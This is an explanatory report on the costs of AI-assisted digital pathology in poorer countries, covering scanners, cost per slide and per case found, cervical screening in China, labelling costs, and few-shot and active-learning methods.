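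Reading slides is a small part of the bill because salaries are low. In Butaro, staff time for the antibody tests cost about 10 cents a minute, averaged over technicians and pathologists. Software prices do not fall with local salaries. Van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*, informally asked several companies about prices and concluded that €1 to €3 per image was reasonable in the Netherlands. At €3, the fee for one image would roughly equal what Butaro spends on all the staff who prepare and read a patient's routine slides.

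Where pathologists are scarce, their salaries understate their value. If a hospital cannot hire a second pathologist at a salary it can afford, the value of an hour freed by software is the extra patients the first can diagnose in that time. So in a poor country, AI reading is hard to justify as a way to save money, but it may be justified if it lets the same pathologist diagnose more patients. This applies only if she has more samples than she can read, and in much of Africa she does not, because too few reach her.

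### What a hospital has to buy

For India, Desai, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the implementation of digital pathology in India*, give these prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Scanner that holds more than 100 slides | $100,000–400,000 |
| Medical-grade display | $5,500–39,500 |
| Server with graphics processors | $20,000–40,000 |
| Image-analysis software | About $20,000, with extra features costing $100,000 |
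| Simple storage system for 250,000 slides a year, with images online for three months | About $90,000 |

The cheapest scanner, display, server and software cost $145,500 in total, before storage. Most of the prices come from a 2021 white paper by the Digital Pathology Association rather than from Indian purchases, so import duty, freight or a negotiated discount could change them considerably. Three of the nine authors work for Roche, which sells slide scanners. Using a microscope that costs a few hundred dollars would reduce only the first row of the table.

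A compressed slide image takes up 300 to 800 megabytes, so a laboratory that scans 5,000 slides a year needs another 1.5 to 4 terabytes of storage each year unless it deletes old images. The internet connection can be a tighter limit. Pathologists at Tata Memorial Centre in Mumbai who reported from home had trouble only at speeds below 10 megabits a second, but a viewer loads only the part of the slide on the screen. Sending a whole compressed file at 10 megabits a second takes 4 to 11 minutes, so uploading 50 slides to an online service would occupy the line for 3 to 9 hours.

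Bani (2026), in *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, recommends running the software on a modest local server and using the cloud only where the connection allows. The hospital then has another machine to power, cool and repair. Bani's list of costs for LMIC hospitals also includes maintenance, calibration and power conditioning, which protects equipment from an unsteady supply. Prices for these are scarce. Even in their careful Rwandan costing, Erfani and colleagues had to assume that the laboratory used a quarter of the hospital's electricity.

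Checking the software is a recurring cost too. Bani advises each laboratory to keep a small set of its own slides with known answers, test the model on them before use, and repeat the test after any change of stain, scanner or software version. A pathologist usually has to establish those answers. In the East African cervical project, accuracy often dropped with a new batch of stain, so a laboratory with irregular supplies might have to retest often. Once a hospital has stored years of images in one company's format, it also has little bargaining power over the price of its next licence, and Bani suggests that contracts guarantee its right to leave with its data.

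### Why small laboratories pay more

A simple formula combines these items:

cost per slide = (purchase price ÷ years of use + yearly upkeep) ÷ slides per year + running cost per slide

A hypothetical scanner that costs $100,000, lasts five years and needs $10,000 of upkeep a year has a fixed cost of $20,000 + $10,000 = $30,000 a year. Before running costs, that is $6 a slide for a laboratory that scans 5,000 slides a year and $0.60 a slide for one that scans 50,000.

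Many rural laboratories are much smaller than either. The laboratory in Tanguiéta, with about 530 patients a year, would have paid about $56 a slide for the same scanner, assuming one slide per patient. Muhimbili, a national hospital with 40 samples a day, would have paid about $3. The scanner also costs the same on days when a power cut or a missing reagent stops the laboratory from making slides.

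The formula treats the running cost per slide as fixed, but this cost is also higher in small laboratories. Butaro, which tests about 360 breast cancers a year, used only 70% of each vial of antibody, and the marker tests cost $67.33 a patient. They would cost $60.07 if it used 90% and $72.85 if it used 60%. Freight also costs more per patient when fewer patients are tested. Morrell and colleagues also costed a DNA test for lymphoma whose reagents came from Oxford on dry ice. One shipment cost $3,150 and served about 60 patients, or roughly $52 each, and a smaller shipment would have cost nearly as much.

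*Antimicrobial resistance detection in Southeast Asian hospitals* found that microbiology laboratories in the region also spent less per specimen at higher volumes: $22 to $31 at low volume and $11 to $12 at medium or high volume.

Estimates of how soon digital pathology pays for itself come mostly from large hospitals. *Breaking Barriers*, a review of AI in poorly resourced health systems, cites a department with 45 pathologists and 80,000 specimens a year that would break even after two years if productivity rose by 10%. A laboratory with half that volume, still about four times what Muhimbili handles, would need four years. Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York expected to take seven years. Part of its savings would come from fewer antibody tests and fewer requests for stored glass slides, so a laboratory that has few of either would save little in these areas.

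Sharing a scanner is the obvious remedy, and Desai and colleagues recommend central scanning hubs for India's smaller laboratories. Kusano and Shiomi (2026), in *Digital Transformation in Pathology*, report that five linked Japanese hospitals each handled between 1,232 and 9,787 tissue specimens in 2025. At one slide per specimen, the hypothetical scanner would cost the smallest hospital $24 a slide on its own, or about $1 a slide if all five shared it. But the hospitals would have to courier their glass slides to the scanner, which would add fees and bring back some of the delay that digital images were meant to remove. Instead of sharing a scanner, the Japanese group can concentrate expensive stains at particular sites and send the results to the other hospitals as images.

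### The cost of finding one case

Cost per slide is a poor measure of value if most slides are normal. For screening, cost per case found is more useful, and it also depends on how common the disease is, how accurate the test is and how many people return for follow-up.

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people at $10 each, and 1% of them have the disease. The test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and a confirmatory examination costs $50 (in Butaro, consultations and the biopsy came to about $52). Screening costs $100,000. The test flags 90 of the 100 people with the disease and 495 of the 9,900 without it. Confirming all 585 costs $29,250, so the programme finds 90 cases for $129,250, or about $1,436 each.

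If only half of those flagged return, the programme finds 45 cases. Confirmation now costs $14,625, but the screening still costs $100,000, and each case costs about $2,547. In general,

cost per case = (*s* + *r* × *c* × *f*) ÷ (*r* × *p* × sensitivity)

where *s* is the price of the screening test, *c* the price of confirmation, *f* the share of people flagged, *r* the share of those who return, and *p* the share who have the disease.

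With half the people returning, cutting the price of the test by $1 would lower the cost per case to $2,325. Raising the return rate from 50% to 60% would lower it to $2,177. To achieve that, the programme could spend up to $34 per flagged person on phone calls and bus fares without raising the cost per case. The rarity of the disease has a larger effect than either change. If one person in 500 had the disease and everyone returned, each case would cost about $6,990.

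*Cervical cancer screening aided by artificial intelligence, China* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest real-world example, a programme that screened 1.52 million women in Hubei, a province in central China, between 2017 and 2021. Local health workers took the samples. Landing, a company in Wuhan, prepared and scanned most of the slides and ran the software. Health workers with two to three weeks of special training then reviewed every result, and pathologists checked all the positive results and a tenth of the negative ones.

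The provincial government paid $6.31 per woman, of which $5.28 was for the online screening and $1.03 for administration. That is low for a service with so much human review, partly because a single Landing scanner could process 1,000 slides a day. The price also leaves out mobile coverage and the wages of staff at the sampling sites. Every village already had a 4G signal, and the health centres and hospitals that took the samples paid their own staff. Several of the authors work at Landing's research institutes, and the company had won the contract to run the programme.

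Doctors recommended a biopsy to 30,486 women, but only 19,495 had one. Those biopsies found 2,785 precancerous lesions and 191 cancers. At $6.31 for each woman screened, the programme spent about $3,220 per case found, apparently excluding the cost of the biopsies. If the 10,991 women who missed their biopsies were as likely to have a precancerous lesion or cancer as those who attended, about 1,700 more cases went unconfirmed. Confirming them would have lowered the screening cost to about $2,060 per case.

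### Cheaper than what?

A price means little without an alternative to compare it with, and the alternative differs from place to place.

An AI service always adds to spending when it diagnoses a woman who would otherwise get no diagnosis, because the health service currently spends nothing on diagnosing her. Whether the new spending is worthwhile depends on how much it improves health compared with using the money for surgery, drugs or vaccines. It improves health very little if she cannot get treatment afterwards.

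Where nurses already inspect the cervix with acetic acid, the alternative is less accurate but gives an immediate result. Suppose, again with invented figures, that visual inspection costs $3, has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 85%, and leads to a $50 examination during the same visit. Among the same 10,000 people, it would find 60 cases at about $1,790 each. The more accurate test in the earlier example finds 90 cases if everyone returns, but only 45, at $2,547 each, if half do. A slow result can therefore cancel out a large advantage in accuracy. This is a strong argument for systems like the one in Kenya that return a result in under an hour, provided that someone can act on it before the woman goes home.

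The closest alternative to AI is having a pathologist read the images remotely. This needs the same slide, scanner and connection, so the software can save only the pathologist's time, which costs a few dollars a case at Tanzanian salaries. That saving would rarely be enough to decide between them. AI makes more sense where no pathologist is available to read the images promptly, or where pathologists have so many images that sorting them first would help. In Hubei, some pathologists from large hospitals read cases online in their spare time for a fee per case, so the two approaches can also be combined.

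A newly trained pathologist needs a laboratory too, but she can both run it and read its slides. A fair comparison would weigh the cost of her training and career salary against that of several generations of scanners and licences. Neither the Tanzanian nor the Rwandan costing includes this comparison.

### AI-read smears or HPV tests?

In cervical screening, changing what AI is compared with can reverse the conclusion. Comparing AI-read smears with human-read smears assumes that smears are the right test. Stanek-Widera, Borowczak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cytology* that WHO prefers HPV testing as the first test, with cytology used mainly for triage, which means deciding which HPV-positive women need further examination.

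Zhu and colleagues defend cytology on cost, arguing that HPV testing is too expensive for large populations in countries like China. They say the real obstacle to cheap cytology has been a shortage of people to read the smears, which software relieves. *Strategies to eliminate cervical cancer in China* makes a similar case and says that large-scale HPV testing there needs more evidence. China has shown that AI-read smears can reach large numbers of women. Its first province-wide programme screened about 12.67 million within three years, according to *Factors Influencing Universal Coverage of AI-Assisted Cervical Cancer Screening*.

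In China, screening with HPV tests led to a slightly lower referral rate than screening with cytology (smear tests), although more women tested positive. *Real-world effectiveness of primary screening with high-risk human papillomavirus testing* analysed the records of 1.16 million women whom the national programme screened in rural areas between 2015 and 2017. HPV tests were positive in 10.1% of women, compared with 4.0% for cytology. Most HPV-positive women had a second test before referral, and 3.5% of the HPV group needed colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix under magnification, compared with 4.0% of the cytology group. The cytology group's higher rate was mostly due to the low threshold for referring women after a smear.

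Randomised trials have also found that HPV testing is more sensitive than cytology and that a negative result gives reassurance for longer. A programme can therefore test less often, so comparing the prices of single tests is misleading. WHO's target is for women to have a high-performance test by the age of 35 and another by 45. Screening with smears every three years from 35 to 44 would instead take four rounds, which at Hubei's price would cost about $25 a woman. Two HPV tests would cost no more than that if each cost $12.60 or less, and women would have to attend half as often. The choice between them would depend largely on whether a country can buy and process HPV tests at that price.

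AI-read cytology has a clearer role in triage. Stanek-Widera and colleagues describe a model that reads double-stained smears from HPV-positive women. It detected 88.1% of the most serious precancers and cancers, and it would have sent 41.9% of the women for colposcopy, compared with 60.1% for ordinary cytology. In another study, AI-read smears were about as sensitive as those read by cytologists and reduced referrals by 9.4 percentage points. Software can also help with borderline smears, which are commonly followed up with an HPV test. One model was slightly more sensitive than the HPV test at finding precancers (92.9% against 89.3%) and more specific (49.7% against 34.3%), and it required no further purchases once the smear was digital.

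Triage raises the scanner's cost per smear because there are fewer smears to read. If 10% of women are HPV-positive, a programme that tests 10,000 women a year has about 1,000 smears to read, and the hypothetical scanner would cost $30 a smear instead of $3. The scanner would still cost $3 per woman tested, but the programme would also have to pay for the HPV tests. A small district might do better to send those 1,000 slides to a larger laboratory.

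AI cytology looks like a second step for busy laboratories in countries that can afford and supply HPV tests. It may be the best option for now in countries that cannot do so but already offer smears. Building a new smear service around the software is harder to justify, because the country would pay for sample collection, staining and scanners to deliver a test that WHO no longer prefers.

### How reliable are the economic studies?

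Published studies tend to conclude that medical AI is good value, but they often leave out much of its cost. *Technological Maturity and Cost-Effectiveness of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, by Godoy Junior, Boverhof and colleagues, reviewed 117 economic evaluations from all branches of medicine. Most reported savings or good value for money, but only 28% included the cost of installing the system and 57% the cost of running it. In 63% of the studies, the tool was at level 4 or 5 on a nine-level scale of readiness for clinical use, so the researchers were estimating the value of tools that few clinics had tried.

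El Arab and Al Moosa (2025), in *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence*, examined 19 studies and noted similar gaps in infrastructure and indirect costs, which they think may have led to overstated benefits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review of the Methods and Quality of Economic Evaluations*, found 17 studies of AI in cancer screening or diagnosis. The main results were favourable but did not hold up consistently when the researchers varied their assumptions. The studies also included little information on how the tools would be put into practice or how results might differ between populations, which a hospital in Malawi or Nepal would need in order to use a result from Europe.

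The software fee is one of the assumptions that matter most. *Cost-effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence as a Decision-Support System* (Gomez Rossi, Rojas-Perilla and colleagues, 2022) modelled AI for skin cancer, tooth decay and diabetic eye disease. Health improved modestly, and the benefits were very sensitive to the fee. *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology* (Olthof, Kaljouw and colleagues, 2024) handled this kind of uncertainty well by modelling 198 combinations of accuracy and savings for computer-assisted triage in the Netherlands. It also used the right comparator, manual triage within an HPV programme.

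The trial by van Dooijeweert and colleagues shows how an omitted fee can matter. Pathologists in Utrecht checked lymph nodes for breast cancer cells and ordered antibody stains, at about €25 each, when they saw none on the routine slides. With AI help they found more of the small tumours on the routine slides and needed fewer stains, which saved about €3,000 over the trial. That estimate leaves out the cost of software, hardware and IT staff, because the hospital had bought the tool as part of a package and could not give its exact price.

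The researchers argue that a fee of €1 to €3 per image would be small beside the €25 saved on each stain. But a laboratory pays the fee for every image and saves €25 only when it skips a stain. The 100 specimens in the AI group produced about 945 images, so the fees would have totalled €945 to €2,835. At €3 per image, they would have used up almost all of the saving. The team estimates much larger savings, €7,500 to €12,500 per 100 patients, if laboratories stopped staining most nodes that look clear with AI help. That would change medical policy and carry some risk of missed tumours. A laboratory that cannot afford antibody stains for lymph nodes would save nothing under either policy, though its pathologists might still miss fewer tumours.

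There is little cost evidence from poorer countries. Desai and colleagues rate the evidence on cost-effectiveness in India as weak, and say that most cost analyses of digital pathology come from single academic centres. The figures from Hubei are the most substantial from a middle-income country, but the company that sold the service helped to produce them. In sub-Saharan Africa, even the cost of ordinary diagnosis is poorly known. Erfani and colleagues cite a review of breast cancer costings in LMICs that found only two from the region, in Kenya and Nigeria. Neither included the marker tests that made up almost half the cost in Butaro.

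## What does labelled medical data cost, and how far can newer methods cut the bill?

The costs so far all start from a finished model. Developers need labelled slides to build one, and a hospital needs its own labelled slides to test whether the model works there. Ochi, Komura and Ishikawa (2024), in *Pathology Foundation Models*, estimate that labelling costs about $12 a slide. They took a pathologist's average pay, $149 an hour, from an American salary website and assumed each slide takes five minutes.

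Their estimate extends to any dataset:

labelling cost = slides × readers × minutes per reading × hourly pay ÷ 60

If one pathologist spends five minutes on each slide, at about $149 an hour, labelling 10,000 slides takes 833 hours and costs about $124,000. If two pathologists each spend 15 minutes on every slide, the work takes 5,000 hours and costs about $745,000. Both assumptions are realistic when someone has to outline the tumour. Giving a single diagnosis for the whole slide can take much less than five minutes.

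### How long a label takes

In *PRET is a few-shot system for pan-cancer recognition without example training*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) timed 11 pathologists on 79 slides from several organs. Giving the whole slide one diagnosis took 15.4 seconds on average. Drawing a box around the tumour took 44.5 seconds, a rough outline 85.1 seconds and an exact outline 537.2 seconds, or about nine minutes.

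Slides take longer to label when the tissue is harder to interpret or the labels are more detailed. Drawing rough outlines on slides of melanoma, a skin cancer, took about 15 minutes a slide in *Deep Learning Approach to Classify Cutaneous Melanoma in a Whole Slide Image* (Li, Abe and colleagues, 2023). In *PathNarratives* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023), pathologists labelled 174 bowel slides in two stages. Circling the large lesions took 1.7 minutes a slide. Marking the typical features and giving the reasons for each diagnosis took 46 minutes on average, and up to 99.

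Labels for single cells take the most work. For *A Cytology Dataset for Early Detection of Oral Squamous Cell Carcinoma*, Jain, Pati and colleagues (2025) collected brush samples from the mouths of 234 people at ten Indian hospitals. A pathologist spent about five minutes per slide choosing regions, usually five. Tracing and grading every nucleus then took about 15 minutes per region, bringing the total to about 80 minutes a slide.

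| Label | Time per slide | Cost at $149 an hour | Cost of 10,000 slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis for the slide | 15.4 seconds | $0.64 | $6,400 |
| Ochi's assumption | 5 minutes | $12.42 | $124,000 |
| Exact tumour outline | 9 minutes | $22 | $222,000 |
| Rough melanoma outline | 15 minutes | $37 | $372,500 |
| Features and reasons, bowel | 46 minutes | $115 | $1.15 million |
| Every nucleus in five regions | 80 minutes | $199 | $1.99 million |

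The extra detail is not always worth the time. Zhang, He and colleagues trained one model on the quick labels and another on the detailed ones, which took 27 times as long. Accuracy rose from 79.6% to 85.3%, but the test images all came from four slides, so the result is weak evidence for using the detailed labels.

These times cover only work at the screen, and a practising pathologist has few hours for it. *Development and operation of a digital platform for sharing pathology image data* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a government-funded project at three South Korean hospitals. Six pathologists outlined tumours alongside their clinical work and finished about one slide a day on average. Three of them shared 900 slides of colon cancer, which would have taken 300 working days if each finished one a day. At the same pace, all six would need more than six years for 10,000 slides,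 however much money the project had.

### Permission, scanning and storage

The $12 leaves out the work done before a pathologist opens the image. A team first needs permission to use the slides. Jain and colleagues obtained ethics clearance from every participating hospital and from the Indian Council of Medical Research for a collection of 368 slides. In South Korea, the law required patients' consent for samples taken after February 2013, so Kang and colleagues had to exclude later cases without it. They also consulted a law firm twice about the privacy law and learned that they could not avoid responsibility under it. They recommend asking for consent when the hospital collects the data. An ethics application takes about as much work for 300 slides as for 30,000, so small datasets require more work per slide.

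Next, someone has to find the glass slides, scan them and remove the patients' identities. A slide scanner usually also photographs the sticker on the glass, which may carry a name or hospital number. The Korean team deleted that photograph from each file and replaced the file name with a temporary research number, then with a random name when they moved the images to the public server.

Storage costs continue as long as the dataset is available. Kang and colleagues paid about $100 a month for cloud services at first and more than $1,000 a month by 2020, by which time they had released 1,781 slides. That is roughly $7 a slide per year, so keeping a slide online for two years costs more than Ochi's estimate for labelling one. The team was considering a move to a local server.

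### Second readers and the true answer

Pathologists often disagree, so careful projects pay for more than one opinion. At least two experts independently examined each of the Indian slides and settled their differences by consensus. *EviPathBench* (2026) describes a cheaper arrangement for a collection of 1,822 slides. Ten pathologists labelled the same 50 slides, which showed how consistent they were. One pathologist then labelled each remaining slide, and a supervisor reviewed the work and sent it back until it passed. A review should take less time than a fresh reading, though a supervisor who sees the first answer may be inclined to accept it.

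Keeping many readers at work is difficult. The *Pilot study to evaluate tools to collect pathologist annotations* gathered 7,373 labels from 29 pathologists between February 2020 and May 2021. Only seven completed all 640 regions on at least one of the study's three platforms. The first 80 regions received 16 readings each, and the rest received seven to nine.

Some teams drop the slides on which experts disagree. In the melanoma study, three pathologists reviewed the specimens and found 97 melanomas, but the team excluded 19 of them because the diagnoses were inconsistent. Fourteen of the 19 were melanoma in situ, an early form confined to the top layer of the skin. The finished model missed 11 melanomas in the test set, all of them in situ. Li, Abe and colleagues attribute such errors to a lack of training cases. Dropping disputed slides wastes the money already spent on them and removes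 the difficult cases that doctors would most want help with.

Training a model to predict a tumour's markers requires laboratory results as labels, which adding more readers cannot supply. *nnMIL* (Luo, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) used a collection of 1,058 breast biopsies with known results for the three markers that guide treatment. Where hospitals test for these markers routinely, the labels already exist in the records. At the Rwandan hospital in Butaro, the three tests cost $67.33 a patient, so producing the same labels from scratch would cost about $71,000. Hospitals that cannot afford the tests have the most use for a model that replaces them, but they would have to pay to test many of their own patients to train or check one on them.

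Other labels depend on what happens to the patient later. *Colorectal cancer in Tanzania* (Akoko, Brand and colleagues, 2023) reports that 85% of 332 patients with bowel cancer at Bugando, a large referral hospital, were lost to follow-up within six months of discharge. A team training a model to predict survival would have had outcomes for about 50 of them. To get the rest, it would have needed staff to trace patients for years, and no estimate of cost per slide includes that work.

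### Five thousand hours in Tanzania

Lower wages seem to remove much of the cost. At Butaro's staff rate of about 10 cents a minute, the 5,000 hours that cost $745,000 in the United States would cost about $30,000.

But a country with few pathologists has few hours of their time available for labelling. Akoko and colleagues count about 43 anatomical pathologists, who examine tissue, for Tanzania's 61.7 million people. Split equally among them, 5,000 hours would be about 116 hours each, or nearly three working weeks. *The Diagnostic Evolution of Haematological Neoplasms* cites one pathologist per million people in 2020, which would reduce each share to about 80 hours. Wendimagegn reports about 110 pathologists for more than 120 million people in Ethiopia, where each share would be about 45 hours.

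A country could perhaps label one such dataset, but labelling ten, for ten common diseases, would occupy all of Tanzania's pathologists for more than half a year. The work would also fall on the few hospitals that have scanners. Gilbert Nkya, a pathologist at Kilimanjaro Christian Medical Centre, writes in The Pathologist's *Pathology in Hard Times* that his hospital has one scanner and four general pathologists. If those four labelled the 10,000 slides, each would spend 1,250 hours on the task, or more than seven months of full-time work.

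Those hours would otherwise go to patient care, so their full cost is higher than $30,000. If a pathologist needs 15 minutes for a patient's slides, 5,000 hours would be enough to diagnose 20,000 patients. Muhimbili, the national hospital, receives about that many samples in two years.

The loss is smaller where pathologists receive few samples and have time to spare, but they also have few slides to label. They could label images from busier hospitals if their internet connections allowed it. Foreign pathologists could label the images without taking time from local patients, but the cost would be closer to $745,000 than to $30,000.

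Budgets would show which of these costs matter most, but none seem to have been published for pathology datasets in LMICs. Jain and colleagues give labelling times but no costs. At those times, labelling the nuclei in 858 regions on 168 slides of their dataset would take about 229 hours. That would cost $34,000 at American pay and $1,400 at Butaro's. Neither figure includes the collection of samples at ten hospitals over 16 months, the scanning, or the two experts who diagnosed each slide.

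The hours of labelling also failed to produce a usable detector of abnormal cells. The Indian team graded nuclei from 1 to 4 and trained four standard networks on the labelled data. The best network found nuclei well but scored only 0.16 for grade 3 and 0.19 for grade 4, where 1 is a perfect score. The team thinks the training data contained too few nuclei of these two grades.

### Drawing less

The most direct way to save a pathologist's time is to have her correct outlines drawn by software. Kang's team adopted this method after their pathologists had outlined all 900 colon slides by hand, and used it for 1,477 of their 3,100 slides. They measured overlap as the area inside both the software's outline and the pathologist's, divided by the area inside either. The overlap was 0.86 for prostate and 0.80 for kidney, but only 0.66 for pancreas. For liver, it rose from 0.62 to 0.83 after the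 pathologists had corrected the software's outlines.

They write that correcting an outline saved time, but also that the method did not noticeably reduce the pathologists' workload. They published no timings that could resolve this inconsistency. Correcting a poor outline may well take as long as drawing a new one.

Slide-level labels require no drawing. With multiple instance learning, a model learns which tiles matter from the diagnosis alone, which takes 15 seconds to enter or comes free from the patient's record. But the model needs many more slides. Li, Ning and colleagues cite an earlier project that used nearly 45,000 slides for three cancer-detection tasks. Labelling them at 15.4 seconds each would take only about 193 hours, but someone would still need to have that many slides and scan them.

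Free labels also require usable records. Nkya says his hospital has only narrative reports, with many gaps and no standard form. A program can find a tumour's grade on a standard form in seconds, but with free text, someone has to read each report or check what a language model extracts from it. Neither method can recover a grade that the pathologist never wrote down.

nnMIL is a recent attempt to get more out of slide-level labels. Slides contain different numbers of tiles, so most earlier programs trained on one slide at a time, which makes learning unstable. nnMIL draws the same number of tiles at random from each slide and can therefore learn from many slides at once. To classify a new slide, it makes several predictions from overlapping parts of the tile descriptions and averages them. If these predictions disagree, it marks the case as uncertain.

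Luo and colleagues tested it on 35 tasks and nearly 40,000 slides, and on average it did better than seven existing methods. In a bowel cancer collection, 5.0% of its diagnoses were wrong. The error rate fell to 2.0% when the team set aside the tenth of slides with the most uncertain results. A pathologist could concentrate on those slides. Results were much weaker on a breast collection of only 547 samples, where average accuracy over seven diagnoses was 44%, compared with 14% for guessing. Seven-way diagnosis is difficult, so the small number of slides may not be the only reason.

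### Learning from unlabelled slides

Foundation models reduce the number of labels needed because they can learn to describe tissue in general without a pathologist. They need a pathologist's labels only to learn which descriptions indicate cancer.

For the first, developers typically make two altered copies of a tile, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours, and train a network to produce similar descriptions of both. The descriptions therefore come to reflect the tissue the copies share rather than the alterations. After millions of tiles, similar tissue gets similar descriptions, even though nobody has labelled any of it. Developers can then fit a small classifier to these descriptions, using far fewer labelled slides than they would need to train a whole network.

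The first version of the foundation model Virchow was trained on 1,488,550 slides from 119,629 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering. Labelling them at Ochi and colleagues' figure of $12.42 per slide would have cost about $18 million. Foundation models avoid that expense but not the cost of scanning, and their developers depend on institutions with large digital archives. Ochi and colleagues list ten models from 2022 to 2024, and most of the slide collections they name come from the United States and Europe. A laboratory in Dar es Salaam can download many of these models without paying for that work, but the models may represent its own stains and diseases less well.

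### Choosing which slides to label

Active learning uses a model to help choose which slides a pathologist should label next, so that the pathologist can skip slides similar to those the model already handles well. In *Slide-Level Active Learning Reduces Annotation Burden in H&E images*, Vali, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, SHAL, on bowel cancer slides with about ten kinds of tissue to outline.

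SHAL starts with ten randomly chosen slides. It trains a model on them, applies the model to the remaining slides and measures its uncertainty in two ways. The first is entropy. If the model gives tissue type *c* a probability *p*ᶜ at some point of the image, then

*U*₁ = −Σ *p*ᶜ log *p*ᶜ

which is low when one type is nearly certain and high when several are equally likely. For the second measure, *U*₂, the program runs the model several times with random parts of the network switched off and checks how much the answers differ. It combines the two as

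*S* = (1 − *λ*)*U*₁ + *λU*₂

where *λ* rises from 0 in the first round to 1 in the last. Tiles that probably contain rare tissue get a higher score. The program averages the 20 highest-scoring tiles on each slide, adds the 20 top slides to the training set and starts again.

The team measured success by the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. SHAL reached 0.80 with 50 slides, while random choice needed 70. To reach 0.83, SHAL needed 70 slides and random choice needed 110. The models also performed well on slides from five other hospitals, where SHAL scored 0.815 with 110 slides and random choice scored 0.801.

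The saving is real, but its size is uncertain. Slides arrived in batches of 20, so a gap of one batch could mean a saving of anywhere from 1 to 39 slides. With only 30 slides, SHAL did worse on the test set than random choice, 0.69 against 0.73. All 190 slides in the pool had labels before the experiment began, and the program used those labels to discard tiles that were mostly background, which a hospital starting with unlabelled slides could not do.

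Even labelling 20 fewer slides, at 15 minutes each, would save only five hours, or $745 at American pay. The hospital would still have to scan the whole pool so that the model could select from it, and have someone retrain the model between rounds. Active learning is therefore most useful when scans already exist and the labels are very detailed.

The same idea works within a slide. *Whole-Slide Image Analysis under Realistic Few-Shot Annotation Protocols* (2026) describes a procedure in which, after each round, the pathologist adds one mark per tissue type at a spot the model misclassified in that round. She no longer labels areas the model already classifies correctly, but she has to look through its results to find the errors.

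### PRET and learning from eight slides

Few-shot methods try to manage with a handful of labelled examples. PRET, the system that Li, Ning and colleagues built, does so without training a new model for each disease:

1. A pathologist labels between one and eight example slides, with a diagnosis, a box or an outline.
2. A foundation model describes every tile on the examples, and PRET tags each tile as tumour or normal according to the pathologist's label.
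3. The foundation model describes the tiles of a new slide in the same way.
4. PRET compares each new tile with the tagged ones and scores it by the examples it most resembles.
5. It combines the tile scores into one result for the slide, giving more weight to the informative tiles.

Older few-shot methods average all the tiles on a slide before comparing, so a tumour that fills 20 of 10,000 tiles barely changes the average. PRET compares the tiles one by one and can still find such a tumour.

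The team tested PRET on 4,484 slides in 23 sets from the United States, China and the Netherlands. It outperformed other methods that need no training on 20 of the 23 sets, and its AUC was above 0.97 on 15. On a well-known test of finding breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes, it reached an AUC of 0.987 with eight example slides, while conventional methods scored lower with 243.

PRET did better than eleven pathologists working at normal speed, who had averaged 0.81 on the same test. When the team set PRET to the same specificity as a pathologist who had unlimited time, both found about 94% of the cancers.

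Using eight slides instead of 243 is a thirtyfold reduction, but it may not save the pathologist any time. The conventional methods learned from slide-level labels, which take 15.4 seconds each, or about an hour for 243 slides. Outlining tumours exactly on eight slides takes 72 minutes. If boxes or diagnoses are good enough, labelling for PRET takes only a few minutes. Li, Ning and colleagues report that a plain diagnosis worked best in about a third of the tasks, mainly for large tumours, while boxes or outlines helped with small ones. The greater advantage is that a hospital has to find, clear and scan only eight slides.

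PRET also detected thyroid cancer with an AUC of 0.987 in Qinghai, one of China's poorest provinces by total output. The result is encouraging, but the slides came from the province's cancer hospital, which already had a working laboratory.

Differences between hospitals were a bigger problem. With eight examples, results varied by about 9 percentage points for lymph nodes and 16 for two types of lung cancer, which the team attributes mainly to differences in staining. With so few examples, one unusual slide can also skew the results, and models trained on much more data may still be better at telling cancer types apart. To find out whether eight examples are enough for a particular disease and hospital, users have to test PRET on other slides with known answers, and Li, Ning and colleagues needed 4,484 such slides for their own tests.

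### How many slides a local test needs

None of these methods removes the need for test labels. A model can learn from eight slides, but eight slides cannot show how often it is wrong. To estimate a sensitivity *p* to within a margin *d*, with the usual 95% confidence, a hospital needs about

*n* = 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

patients who have the disease. For a sensitivity of about 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 138 patients. A margin of 10 points needs only 35, but then the hospital could not tell a model that misses 1 cancer in 20 from one that misses 1 in 5.

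It may be easy to find 138 cancers among biopsies of suspicious lumps, but it is hard in screening. If 2% of women have a precancerous lesion, a programme has to examine about 6,900 smears to collect 138 lesions. If two readers each spend five minutes on every smear, that takes 1,150 hours in total. Choosing known cancers from an archive is much cheaper, but the archive contains only cancers that somebody recognised, so the model would look better than it is.

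Cases of rare diseases are even harder to collect. Li, Ning and colleagues cite a catalogue of nearly 900 tumour types, whereas the largest public slide collection covers 32 cancers. If a tumour accounts for 1 in 1,000 samples, a hospital like Muhimbili, with about 10,000 samples a year, would need nearly 14 years to collect 138 cases. The laboratory in Tanguiéta, Benin, with about 530 patients a year, would need 260 years. PRET could make a model for such a tumour from a few examples, but hospitals would have to pool their cases to test it properly.

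### The PAR dataset from Erbil

A local test set can take a lot of work to build, as it did at PAR Hospital, a private hospital in Erbil, Iraq. In *The PAR dataset*, Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025) wanted prostate biopsies from the Middle East because public collections come mostly from Western patients. The hospital's archive held 30,056 cases from 2013 to 2024, stored as text documents.

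| Step | Remaining |
|---|---|
| All cases in the archive | 30,056 |
| Reports containing "pros" | 614 |
| Prostate cases | 502 |
| Needle biopsies | 251 |
| After merging 12 follow-up reports with the originals | 239 |
| After excluding cases with lost tissue blocks | 185 |

The team did this sorting by hand. The stain on many of the old slides had faded, so technicians cut new sections from the stored wax blocks and stained them for all 185 patients, 339 slides in total. The laboratory had lost the blocks of another 54 patients, nearly a quarter of those eligible. The pathologists then had to grade the new slides without relying on the original reports.

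An ethics committee at the hospital approved collecting the samples, and the Swedish authority approved scanning them. The reviewers waived the requirement for consent because the team had removed all patient identities. The slides then went to the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, where staff scanned each one on three machines, including a compact scanner that takes one slide at a time and that a small hospital might afford.

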